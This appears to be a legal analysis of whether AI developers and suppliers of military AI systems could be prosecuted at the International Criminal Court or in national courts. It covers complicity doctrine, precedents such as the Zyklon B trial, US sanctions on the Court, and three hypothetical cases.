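Article 25(3)(d) gives the prosecutor an easier route. It applies to anyone who intentionally contributes in any other way to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. As quoted in CJAD's *Common purpose*, it says a person can be guilty if he contributes "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* predicts that prosecutors of suppliers will rely on this provision in practice, so they would not need to stretch the word "purpose"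 in the other provision. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* adds that it can cover outsiders who had no part in the group's plan. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes.

The leading ICC case also involved weapons. In 2014 the Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under article 25(3)(d) for his part in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped obtain and distribute the weapons that made the attack possible, and he knew that the fighters intended to attack civilians. As a militia leader, he was much closer to the crime than a foreign engineer would be.

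Three limits narrow article 25(3)(d). First, judges have required a significant contribution. In the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, who ran a militia's press campaign from Paris, they worried that without this requirement, every grocer and landlord who dealt with a criminal group could be guilty. Second, a supplier who knows that an army has killed civilians, but honestly believes that the deaths were errors, does not know of any criminal intention on the part of its commanders. Third, the group must consist of people, so the provision does not apply if a fully autonomous system acts without human direction.

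Nobody has tested these rules on a technology supplier or an arms company at the ICC. In December 2019 human rights groups asked the prosecutor to investigate executives and officials involved in European arms sales to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, but no public case has followed. Aksenova (2021), in *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*, examines how the Statute's test for complicity would apply to such companies. Villar Orero (2026), in *Contemporary accomplices*, an October 2026 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), considers whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Statute.

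### The lower test in earlier tribunals

Other international tribunals have convicted helpers without requiring proof that assisting the crime was their purpose. The helper must know that the help assists a crime, and the help must have a substantial effect on that crime. The help can be given long before the crime and far away from it. When the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld Charles Taylor's conviction in 2013, it ruled that customary law does not require a purpose to assist.

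This difference would decide Coco's fourth scenario. An intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, knowing the government may misuse it. The government then uses the flags to round up members of one group. The officer did not necessarily want this, so the ICC might acquit him of aiding persecution under article 25(3)(c), but a court applying the customary test could convict him if he knew enough. Some national courts apply a similar test in complicity trials.

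For a short time the ICTY made the test for convicting suppliers much harder to meet. Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, had sent weapons and officers to Bosnian Serb forces that were committing atrocities. In February 2013 the appeals judges acquitted him because they were not satisfied that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes rather than the general war effort. Another appeals bench rejected that requirement less than a year later. An AI company would find the Perišić argument attractive because it too could say it supported an army's lawful operations as well as its unlawful ones.

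### The Zyklon B case and other industrialists

The best-known precedent for prosecuting a supplier is the trial of Bruno Tesch, who owned a pest-control company in Hamburg. His company distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide gas for killing lice and other pests, but did not make it. The company supplied eastern Germany and the occupied territories further east, and its customers included Auschwitz, where the SS used the gas to murder people. It also sold fumigation equipment and trained SS men to handle the gas.

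In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the company's gas technician, Joachim Drosihn. Prosecutors accused them of supplying Zyklon B while knowing that the SS would use it to kill Allied nationals in the camps. All three denied knowing this. The gas also had a legitimate use, since a crowded camp needed a lot of it to control typhus.

The prosecution's most damaging evidence came from Tesch's own office. A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen Tesch's report of a business trip. According to the bookkeeper, Tesch wrote that military officials had complained to him that burying people after mass shootings was unhygienic, and that he had suggested using the gas and offered to train the men. A typist said that Tesch had told her after a trip to Berlin that the gas was being used on human beings.

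The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who ran the company while Tesch was travelling, and the British hanged them in May 1946. The court acquitted Drosihn after its legal adviser told the judges there was no evidence that he could have influenced or stopped the supply.

The judges gave no written reasons, which limits how much later courts can take from the case. It is still good authority for the rule that selling a lawful product can be a crime if the seller knows the buyer will use it for murder. Tesch might well have been convicted at the ICC too, because the SS was a group with a criminal purpose and, if he really suggested the method and trained the men, he did more than fill orders.

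Other trials also depended heavily on evidence of what the defendants knew. The chemical company IG Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, which controlled the sale of Zyklon B. Three of IG Farben's managers sat on Degesch's supervisory board, but in 1948 an American tribunal acquitted them of complicity in the gassings. It accepted that large shipments had gone to the camps but held that knowing about the shipments did not prove that the managers knew about the murders. By the same reasoning, an AI company's figures for sales to an army at war would not show that its managers knew about war crimes.

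The American tribunals also disagreed about how far ordinary business could amount to complicity. One convicted the steel magnate Friedrich Flick partly because he had given the SS large sums while knowing about its crimes. Another acquitted the banker Karl Rasche over loans to SS enterprises that used slave labour, although it found that he knew how they would use the money. The judges compared a loan to the sale of any other commodity. That comparison would have been harder to defend if Rasche had designed the loans around the crimes, so a supplier that adapts its product for an unlawful use is in a weaker position than one that sells a standard version.

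### Whether an AI system can be a subordinate

Article 28 makes superiors responsible if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control. A military commander can be guilty if he "should have known" about the crimes. This is a rare exception to the strict rule in article 30. Civilian superiors, including company managers, can be guilty only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

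A chief executive cannot normally punish foreign soldiers or order them to stop an attack, so soldiers who use the company's product are not the executive's subordinates. The executive does control the company's engineers. The ICTY accepted that a superior could be responsible for subordinates who helped someone else commit a crime. If the ICC took the same view, an executive who ignored clear evidence that the engineers were knowingly assisting war crimes could be guilty. The prosecutor would first have to prove that the engineers were accomplices.

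Scharf and Bazzy go much further, arguing that courts should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and hold whoever controls a system responsible for what it does. They would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, along with military officers. Their main example is Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel targeting systems in Gaza. Humans formally approved the strikes, but Scharf and Bazzy think the speed and complexity of such systems can mean that this approval gives only an illusion of control.

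This proposal addresses a real problem, since an officer who approves a recommendation in seconds may have no criminal intent and the developer may be far away. But it fits article 28 badly. The article requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and as Coco points out, a machine cannot form the necessary intent. He also regards control over a weapon as different in kind from command over people. Another difficulty is that developers often lose control of a system once they deliver it. Article 22 of the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence lawyers would argue that the same caution should apply to forms of responsibility.

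Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators". People would be responsible if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This standard is close to recklessness, so ICC judges could not easily adopt it unless the Statute were amended. Scharf and Bazzy present their ideas as adaptations that judges could make, and reject strict liability. Coco is more cautious about what judges can do with the existing text, although he too thinks states should consider redefining some forms of responsibility or lowering the mental element.

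The ICC may still first examine AI targeting closely in a case based on existing superior responsibility. The warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant allege that they are responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the Court might have to examine how Israeli forces used AI systems to select targets. Such a case would concern political leaders and soldiers, but findings about the systems could put their suppliers on notice.

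### What a prosecutor would need in Case 1

In Case 1, the prosecutor would first have to prove that soldiers or their commanders committed war crimes, not just errors with a faulty system. The best charge against the company's staff would then probably be contributing to a group's crime under article 25(3)(d). The table follows one engineer through an invented contract to show when she might become responsible.

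| What happens | What the engineer knows | Likely position at the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| January: the company delivers a targeting system to the army | The army is at war, but has no record of deliberate attacks on civilians | No complicity |
| March: a strike destroys a block of flats, and the army blames an error | The system or its users can make serious mistakes | Probably no complicity, because she has seen only a risk |
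| May: a UN inquiry finds that commanders are deliberately killing fighters' relatives, and company lawyers send her the report | A credible body says that the commanders intend these crimes | She has notice, which matters for anything she does from now on |
| June: she sends a routine security patch | The same | Arguable, but the patch may be too small a contribution |
| July: at the army's request, she stops the system from warning users that children are in a building | The army wants to carry out such strikes without the warning | A strong case, with some evidence of purpose as well as knowledge |

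*Notice* means information that would make it difficult for staff to claim they thought the attacks were lawful or accidental. A vague news story would be weak evidence of notice, but a letter from investigators with dates, locations and evidence of deliberate targeting would be much stronger, especially if the recipient discussed it with colleagues. Victims' lawyers can give notice themselves by writing to named managers while the contract is still running. Such a letter does not make earlier deliveries criminal, because the prosecutor must show what the staff knew when they provided each kind of help.

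*Continued support* may leave AI suppliers more exposed to criminal liability than traditional arms dealers. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) expects many military AI products to need constant monitoring and updates while in use. Armies that do not fully understand a system may also depend on the supplier's advice. Each time a supplier provides an update after notice, it makes a new decision to help.

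How much control a supplier keeps will often be disputed. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (Batt, 2026) describes a March 2026 hearing between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The department said that deployed models need constant tuning and that developers keep "privileged access" to them. Anthropic denied that it could alter its models after deployment. If a supplier cannot change or withdraw a model, its staff have fewer opportunities to contribute to crimes after learning about them.

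*Tailoring* means adapting a product to the unlawful use. Evidence of it helps to prove both that the contribution was significant and that the engineer wanted to make the crime easier. A company's own rules may also be evidence of intent. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI's policy came to allow some defence work while still prohibiting weapons development, and warns that companies can revise such limits whenever they choose. A ban on lethal targeting would help staff to show that they did not intend it. If managers waived the ban for one army after learning about its attacks, the waiver would be strong evidence against them.

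The people who approve the waiver or renew the contract are better suspects than most engineers. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that a court will hesitate to convict an employee who could not stop the supply, but an engineer who designs the unlawful feature cannot rely on his junior position in the same way. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that technology companies adopt procedures to identify and reduce the risk of taking part in harmful operations. These procedures would also create records of who raised a concern and who dismissed it.

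### Why Cases 2 and 3 probably fail

The attack in Case 2 killed 400 people, but the number of deaths does not make it an international crime. It was not a war crime if it had no connection to an armed conflict. It was probably not a crime against humanity either, because one man with no organisation behind him was not carrying out a policy. Genocide would require proof that he meant to destroy a protected group.

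The case against the managers would still be weak if the attacker had belonged to an armed group waging a campaign against civilians. His crime might then fall within the Statute, but the managers did not know about the group or its intentions when they released the model. They knew from their safety findings only that somebody might misuse it. Overriding those findings may have been reckless or grossly negligent, which some national laws punish, but article 25 requires more. The case could be stronger if the company ran the model on its own servers, learned what the group was planning and still kept its account open.

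In Case 3, there is no crime for which a prosecutor could hold anyone responsible under any form of responsibility. The Statute punishes an attempt only if a person has taken a substantial step that begins to carry out one of its crimes. Training a model is not normally such a step, and the Statute has no general offence of conspiracy or of building something dangerous. Even the war crime on biological weapons that member states added in 2017 covers using them, not developing or possessing them. Unless states create a new crime, such as endangering humanity, the ICC could act only after somebody had used the banned system to commit, or begin to commit, an existing crime.

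## Getting from a complaint to an arrest

Even if the law clearly covered the staff in Case 1, the prosecutor would still have to persuade judges at several stages, and a government would have to arrest the suspects. The table lists these steps in order.

| Stage | Who decides | What could stop Case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission of information | The prosecutor's office | The office sees no crime within the Court's jurisdiction |
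| Preliminary examination | The prosecutor | The attacks are not grave enough, or a state is genuinely investigating the same people |
| Authorisation | Three pre-trial judges, unless a member state or the Security Council referred the situation | The judges find no reasonable basis to proceed |
| Warrant | Pre-trial judges, at the prosecutor's request | The evidence gives no reasonable grounds to believe that a particular employee committed a crime |
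| Arrest | Police and courts where the suspect is | The suspect stays in the United States |
| Confirmation of charges | Pre-trial judges | The evidence falls short of "substantial grounds to believe" |
| Trial | Three trial judges | The accused is absent, or the prosecutor cannot prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

### What a submission starts

Article 15 of the Rome Statute lets the prosecutor act on information from anyone, including a victim's family or an employee of the company. The prosecutor's office received 54,179 such communications between October 2025 and October 2026, according to its annual report, as summarised in TRT Haber's *UCM Savcılığı* (2026). Most go no further, usually because they plainly fall outside the Court's jurisdiction. The sender cannot appeal, but a member state or the Security Council can ask the judges to review the prosecutor's refusal to investigate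 a situation it referred.

Two recent submissions against American officials show how little a filing does by itself. Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN), a Washington-based rights group, announced them on 1 December 2026. The first accuses US officials of complicity in Israeli crimes in Gaza, according to IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Vowed to Dismantle the ICC 'Brick by Brick'*. Like Case 1, it concerns people who supplied an army. It cites the release of 1,800 bombs, 2,000 pounds each, that the Biden administration had held back. The second argues that US sanctions on the Court's officials are an offence against the administration of justice under article 70.

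Only a member state or the Security Council can refer a situation to the Court, although some news reports call these submissions "referrals". DAWN's filings do not make anyone a suspect, and they do not require the prosecutor to investigate or any state to make an arrest. The Court has not announced a decision on DAWN's earlier submission about President Biden and members of his administration.

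The prosecutor could still act on the new filings faster than on most. The Palestine investigation has been open since 2021, so the prosecutor could examine American suppliers as part of it without asking judges to authorise a new one. Victims in Case 1 would have the same advantage if the prosecutor were already investigating the army. Under the Court's rules, the prosecutor can investigate article 70 offences without the judges' permission, and the usual limits on territory and nationality don't apply. These offences carry a maximum sentence of five years.

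Neither filing is known to name a technology executive. IBTimes UK's *Two ICC Filings by Group DAWN Urge Prosecution of Donald Trump* (2026) lists four officials: President Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Court keeps submissions confidential, so somebody may have named an AI executive without announcing it. The closest public example is probably a complaint to the Court that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, described in October 2025. She said it accused her, two ministers and Roberto Cingolani, the chief executive of the arms and electronics company Leonardo, of complicity in genocide. No public case has followed.

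### Gravity and national investigations

On 24 July 2026 the Assembly of States Parties removed the prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct, so the two deputy prosecutors now run preliminary examinations. These examinations have no deadline. In February 2020 Venezuela asked the prosecutor's office to examine whether US sanctions on it were a crime against humanity, and the office closed that examination only in March 2026.

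A case must be grave enough to justify the Court's attention. The prosecutor considers the number of victims and the nature, manner and effects of the crimes. In 2014 the prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza that killed ten people, mainly because the potential cases were not grave enough. Judges asked her to reconsider, but she refused again in 2017 and 2019. A long series of unlawful strikes would probably pass this test. The developer's staff might still not be pursued, because the office usually concentrates on the people most responsible and would probably prioritize generals over software engineers.

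Complementarity gives the home state its best legal way to stop the case. After opening an investigation on his or her own initiative, or on a member's referral, the prosecutor must notify the states that would normally have jurisdiction, including non-members. A state then has one month to tell the prosecutor that it is investigating and ask him or her to defer to it. Once the Court has identified a suspect, the national case must concern the same person and substantially the same conduct. An American inquiry into whether the company had the right export licence would probably not be enough. If the United States genuinely investigated the engineer for complicity in war crimes and decided not to charge her, the Court could not prosecute her.

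The prosecutor's office followed this approach with international forces in Afghanistan. According to TRT Haber, it dealt with their alleged crimes only through national proceedings, working with an Australian special investigator and a British inquiry.

The Security Council could also suspend the investigation in Case 1 for a year at a time under article 16, but any permanent member could veto that. In 2002 and 2003 the United States obtained resolutions that shielded peacekeepers sent by non-member states. In 2004 it gave up seeking another after losing support over photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq.

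### Why the suspect has to be in The Hague

A warrant requires reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, and a reason why arrest is necessary. The judges can keep the warrant secret. A secret warrant would be much more dangerous than a public one for an engineer who lives in California, because she would not know to avoid travelling.

Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial, so the Court cannot convict an American who stays at home. The judges can remove a defendant who keeps disrupting the hearing, and the Court's rules allow some absences, but these exceptions apply only after the defendant has appeared before the Court.

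The judges can confirm charges without the suspect present if the suspect has fled or cannot be found and the Court has taken all reasonable steps to secure their appearance. They first used this power against Joseph Kony, leader of the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, who had evaded a warrant since 2005. They held a hearing without him in September 2025 and confirmed 39 charges that November. His trial cannot begin until he is in custody.

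The Kony procedure may not suit Case 1, because an engineer who still lives at her usual address has not obviously fled and is easy to find. The prosecutor could argue that refusing to surrender and relying on her government's protection puts her in the same position as a fugitive. That would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words, and the judges have not had to decide the point. Even if the argument succeeded, the procedure would produce a public account of the evidence but no verdict.

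### Evidence that stays with the company

The prosecutor would need the company's messages, update records and contracts to show what each person knew. A non-member state has no duty to help obtain them unless it agrees to help or the Security Council requires it to. The Court can only invite the United States to cooperate.

American law makes that cooperation very unlikely. The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 bars courts and state and local agencies from assisting the ICC, and bars the Court's investigators from working in the United States. Senator Christopher Dodd's amendment allows help with cases against foreigners, but the Case 1 staff are mostly American. A Chinese company would face a similar barrier, since China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give foreign judicial bodies data stored in China without official approval.

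The prosecutor would have to look elsewhere for evidence. The territorial state might have captured computers or fragments of the weapons. A British court could order the company's London office to produce documents, although the company might argue that its American parent controls them. Former employees could also come forward, and one engineer with copies of the internal messages might be more useful than years of formal requests.

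### Arrest when a suspect travels

A suspect from a non-member state is most at risk of arrest when she travels. If she enters a member state that has received an ICC request for her arrest and surrender, that state must act on it. A national judge checks her identity and whether the police followed the proper procedure, but may not decide whether the Court was right to issue the warrant.

Whether a suspect reaches the ICC can depend on which country arrests him, as two Libyan cases show. In January 2025 Italian police in Turin arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, the suspect in the Tripoli prison case, on an ICC warrant. An Italian court released him on procedural grounds, and the government flew him home. ICC judges later found that Italy had failed to comply with the Court's request. In July 2025 German police at Berlin's airport arrested Khaled Mohamed Ali El Hishri, whom the prosecutor accuses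 of crimes at the same prison. Germany sent him to The Hague that December.

According to TRT Haber, 34 people wanted by the Court are not yet in its custody. Several are leaders whom few governments would dare to arrest. A software engineer would be easier to detain because she lacks a president's immunity and official aircraft. But the United States would put heavy pressure on whichever government held her, and that government would know this before she arrived. Realistically, a public warrant would make more than a hundred countries, including nearly all of Europe, unsafe for most staff to visit.

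### Agreements not to surrender Americans

The United States has tried to make travel safer for its nationals. Under Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, the Court may not request a surrender that would require a state to break an international agreement making surrender subject to the consent of the "sending State". The drafters mainly had in mind agreements on foreign troops, which usually settle whose courts may try a visiting soldier.

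From 2002 the Bush administration used this clause much more broadly. It persuaded about 100 governments, some of them ICC members, to promise not to surrender Americans without US consent. In July 2003 it suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not agreed. Congress repealed that penalty in 2008, partly because American commanders thought it was damaging relations with useful partners.

These agreements typically cover all US nationals as well as soldiers and officials, so their wording would include the American engineer in Case 1. It is less clear whether article 98(2) protects her. Since 2002 the European Union has held that the article covers only people whom a state has sent abroad, such as soldiers or diplomats, and not tourists or business travellers. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the word "sending" would be nearly redundant. A state that had signed such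 an agreement could raise it with the ICC, whose judges would decide whether the request could go ahead.

Such an agreement does not end the investigation or cancel the warrant, and it gives no protection in a country that never signed one, such as the United Kingdom or Kenya, which both refused. The agreements would normally not protect a British colleague of the engineer anywhere, because they cover mainly Americans and people who work for the US government.

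### How the United States has resisted the Court

The 2002 Act also authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free American soldiers, officials and people working for the US government, as well as comparable people from some allies, if the Court is holding them. Common Dreams' *Arrest Warrants Urged for Trump, Rubio Over Gaza Genocide* notes that critics call it the "Hague Invasion Act". The Act's power to free detainees does not cover an engineer who sells software to a foreign army under a private contract.

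Sanctions protect many more people than the 2002 Act does. Global Sanctions' *US district court judgments on First Amendment freedom of speech rights* (2025) traces them to an order of June 2020, which President Biden revoked in April 2021. President Trump's new order of 6 February 2025 targets efforts to investigate or prosecute "protected persons", a term that includes any American and the citizens of certain allies, unless their governments have accepted the Court's jurisdiction (National Law Review, *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*). Unlike the 2002 Act, the order therefore covers private employees of an AI company. An ICC official who opened a file on the Case 1 staff could face sanctions for doing so.

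The United States has already punished judicial decisions in this way. In August 2025 it sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, for a ruling that authorised the investigation of US personnel in Afghanistan, according to Axios' *Trump administration imposes fresh sanctions on ICC officials* (2025). A year later it sanctioned the Court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer. By early October 2026 the sanctions list had 17 names. Thirteen were current or former ICC staff, including nine of the 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors. The others were a UN expert, Francesca Albanese, and three Palestinian rights groups.

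On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself. The designation freezes the Court's assets under US jurisdiction and generally forbids Americans to do business with it. The Treasury issued four licences at the same time. The broadest permits member states' contributions, salaries, rent and other operating costs for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover software and cloud services, pensions and detainees. According to the State Department's fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the 180-day licence gives member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

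The sanctions are already in force, although some news reports say they will take effect in April, which is when the main licence ends. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that banks outside the United States may refuse the Court's business after that to protect their own access to dollars. The Court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid staff part of their salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). One option under discussion is for the European Central Bank to handle the Court's money. The Court's dependence on American technology companies would be especially awkward in a case against staff of one of those companies.

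The sanctions have already harmed victims. ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that a medical project for them is more than a year late because a partner organisation pulled out. The effect on investigations is harder to judge. In its annual report, the prosecutor's office reported a significant effect on its resources and working methods but no major damage to its cooperation with others, though it said a few organisations were worried about continuing to work with it.

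#### The November court rulings

American opponents of the sanctions have had some success in court. On 23 November 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, issued two rulings. In the first, he held that emergency powers law allowed President Trump to issue the 2025 order, so Judge Prost and two other ICC judges lost their main challenge. They can still pursue their claim that Rubio acted arbitrarily in sanctioning them, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*.

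The second ruling helps people who want to give the Court evidence. DAWN and another group argued that the order's ban on "services" violated their freedom of speech. Furman agreed and barred the government from enforcing the ban against "anyone who provides or receives speech-based services", according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. Hurowitz (2026) points out in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* that earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued. The government had argued that a 2025 Supreme Court decision limited Furman to protecting only the plaintiffs, and it may appeal on that ground.

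Under the ruling, an American engineer in Case 1 could send internal messages to the prosecutor without breaching the services ban. She might still breach her confidentiality agreement or, if she included technical data about a weapon, export control law. The ruling leaves in place the sanctions and the restrictions on money, goods and other services.

### The arguments over the sanctions

The American government says it is defending national sovereignty against a politicised court that claims power over people whose governments never accepted it. Its concerns go beyond Afghanistan and Israel. According to DW, Rubio has said the Court threatens Americans who enforce President Trump's immigration policies or attack boats suspected of carrying drugs. In August 2026 he called the Court's actions a "dangerous precedent for all nations", Massoud reports in *US sanctions imposed on ICC president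 and senior lawyer*.

The Court called its designation "an assault on the rule of law", and Akane promised it would continue its work independently (CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"*). The European Union told the Assembly that the Court does not threaten sovereignty and cited the principle of complementarity, according to ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar "todas las medidas necesarias"* (2026).

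The EU's answer is only partly convincing. A genuine American investigation would indeed block the case, but the ICC's judges would decide whether it was genuine, and the United States rejects their authority to do that. On the other hand, if each government could decide this for itself, any government could protect its own people by announcing an empty inquiry.

Some supporters of the Court want it to change. Japan, its largest contributor, opposes the sanctions and paid its 2027 contribution early. It also asked the Assembly to review the structure and authority of the prosecutor's office and how the Court chooses its cases, according to *Japan stresses unwavering support for rule of law at ICC meeting* (News, 2026). Changes in these areas could address some American complaints without exempting anyone from the Court's jurisdiction.

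Rights groups fear that negotiations will go much further. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the American demands would in effect let the Trump administration decide whom the Court can prosecute. It wants the EU to activate its blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. These fears grew in November, when the United States, China and Russia issued a declaration stressing state consent and officials' immunity. President Trump said the next day that President Putin "especially is not happy with" the Court.

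### The negotiations in The Hague

The Assembly of States Parties opened on 30 November 2026 and sits until 7 December, so it had not yet adopted its final resolutions on 5 December. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said members planned to form a group on the last day to begin talks with the United States, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Hà Lan*. He told the Assembly that any solution must not undermine the Rome Statute.

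Accounts differ on what members might offer. ABC Color's *Países Bajos alerta de 4 meses “cruciales” para proteger a la CPI* (2026) relays a claim by a Dutch organisation, The Rights Forum, that the Netherlands was discussing immunity for heads of state and a bar on prosecuting nationals of non-members. Berendsen did not comment on the claim. According to Arab News, diplomats told Reuters that there were no concrete proposals to amend the Statute, although one idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions.

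These concessions would affect AI developers differently. A bar on prosecuting nationals of non-members would end the case against the American staff in Case 1, but not against their British colleagues. Immunity for heads of state would not protect either group. An exemption for soldiers would protect developers only if it also covered contractors, so companies that supply armies have a strong interest in its wording.

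### The votes needed to change article 12

Members would have to amend article 12 to remove the Court's power over non-members' nationals who commit crimes on member territory. If they cannot reach consensus, article 121 requires two thirds of all members to adopt the amendment. Seven eighths must then ratify it, and it takes effect for every member a year later. With 125 members, adoption would require 84 states and ratification 110.

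| | 125 members | 118 members, if all seven departing states leave |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt | 84 | 79 |
| Ratifications needed | 110 | 104 |
| States that could block it by not ratifying | 16 | 15 |

The EU's 27 members could therefore block an amendment on their own. Even an uncontroversial change can take many years. In 2015 the Assembly voted to delete article 124, which let new members opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Ten years later, the amendment still had far fewer ratifications than it needed. Members also find it hard to agree on jurisdiction. In July 2025 a special session failed to agree on widening the Court's power over aggression and postponed the question to 2029, according to GIPA (2025), a group that campaigns for the change.

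Infokava cites an estimate that a vote on an amendment could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the main American licence expires. Members therefore cannot narrow article 12 before the licence expires. They could promise to try, or the prosecutor could give American suspects a low priority, as happened in the Afghanistan investigation from 2021. Lowering the priority would not need ratification, but a later prosecutor could reverse it, and members expect to elect the next one in December 2027.

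## Prosecuting developers in national courts

National prosecutors can act before the ICC's member states resolve their dispute with the United States. Under the principle of complementarity, national courts have priority over the ICC. National law also covers many more crimes than the four in the Rome Statute, including some that require only carelessness. Many countries can charge a company, and a few can convict a defendant who never comes to court.

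Prosecutors can charge ordinary crimes, such as manslaughter, that took place at least partly in their own country. Universal jurisdiction lets them charge international crimes committed elsewhere. In either case, they may be able to charge the company as well as its staff.

### Ordinary crimes

Police can investigate an ordinary crime while the suspect is abroad. German law, for example, treats a killing as taking place both where the killer acted and where the victim died. A German prosecutor could therefore investigate a manager in California over deaths in Munich.

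Prosecutors normally decide whether to start a case. In France a victim can also apply to an investigating judge, who generally has to look into the complaint even if the prosecutor opposes it. In 2013 French ministers lost the power to give prosecutors orders in individual cases. German and Dutch justice ministers have long been able to instruct prosecutors, although they rarely do so and some Dutch politicians want to abolish the power. The Swedish government has no say in whether crimes committed in Sweden are prosecuted.

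France and the Netherlands will try a defendant who does not appear in court. Germany will not do so for a serious crime, and Sweden does so only in narrow circumstances, such as when the defendant flees after receiving the charges.

The Dutch trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 shows what a trial in the defendants' absence can achieve. In July 2014 a missile brought the airliner down over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard, 196 of them Dutch. The Netherlands had jurisdiction because of the Dutch victims and an agreement with Ukraine. Its prosecutors charged four men with murder and with causing the crash, not with war crimes. None of them came to court. In November 2022 the judges acquitted one and sentenced the other three to life in prison. The families got a public finding of guilt, but none of the three has served any of his sentence.

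### Why manslaughter suits Case 2

To convict a manager of manslaughter by negligence, a national prosecutor has to show that the manager fell badly short of reasonable care and that people died as a result. The prosecutor does not have to prove intent or knowledge, which an ICC prosecutor would have to prove against the managers in Case 2. The company's safety findings, and the record of who overrode them, would be strong evidence of carelessness.

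Causation is much harder to prove in Case 2, because a stranger deliberately committed the murders. In English law, an adult's free and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation. The House of Lords applied this rule in 2007, when it quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had handed a syringe of heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. An English prosecutor would have to argue that the managers' duty of care was precisely a duty to guard against such an attack.

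German courts have been more willing to convict. In July 2016 a gunman killed nine people in Munich with a pistol he had bought through a dark web forum. The man who ran the forum had not sold the pistol and did not know about the plan, but a court in Karlsruhe convicted him in 2018, partly for negligent homicide, and sentenced him to six years. An AI company could reply that it runs a lawful business, whereas the forum had a section for illegal weapons. That difference is important, but the case shows that people who make a weapon available can be criminally liable for a killing that someone else freely chose to commit.

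Under French law, people who cause a death only indirectly are guilty if they deliberately broke a particular safety duty set by law or regulation, or if they committed a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of. An internal memo warning that the model could help somebody build a weapon would be strong evidence of such a fault. The prosecutor would still need to prove a definite causal link to the death. The company would argue that the attacker could have got the same help from another model or a textbook, so the case might depend on records of what he asked and what the model answered.

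French courts have already convicted companies for deaths caused by their products. In 2021 a Paris court found the drug company Servier guilty of manslaughter and aggravated deception over Mediator, a diabetes pill that doctors also prescribed for weight loss and that damaged patients' hearts. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2023. The case is more helpful for proving that an AI developer was careless than for proving that it caused harm, because the pills harmed patients directly.

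Some countries also punish endangerment, even when nobody dies. In France the prosecutor must prove an immediate risk of death or serious injury and a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty. In January 2024 France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, dismissed an endangerment charge against the cement company Lafarge because French workplace safety rules did not apply to its workers in Syria. A prosecutor in Case 2 would have to find a specific safety duty that covered the release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a French court might find that duty too general. An endangerment charge would almost certainly fail in Case 3, since training a model puts nobody in immediate danger. To prosecute the developer there, a host state would need a law that made the training itself a crime.

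### Charging the company

Since the end of 2005, French prosecutors have been able to charge companies with almost any offence. They must show that the company's governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. Dutch courts need only find that they can reasonably attribute the conduct to the company, for example because it was part of normal business. Sweden does not convict companies, but its courts can impose a corporate fine and confiscate the profits of a crime. Germany has no corporate criminal liability, only regulatory fines for companies when a manager commits an offence.

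The authorities that start and stop prosecutions of individuals also do so for companies. Attendance is less of a problem, because a company can appear through a representative or lawyer and a court cannot imprison it.

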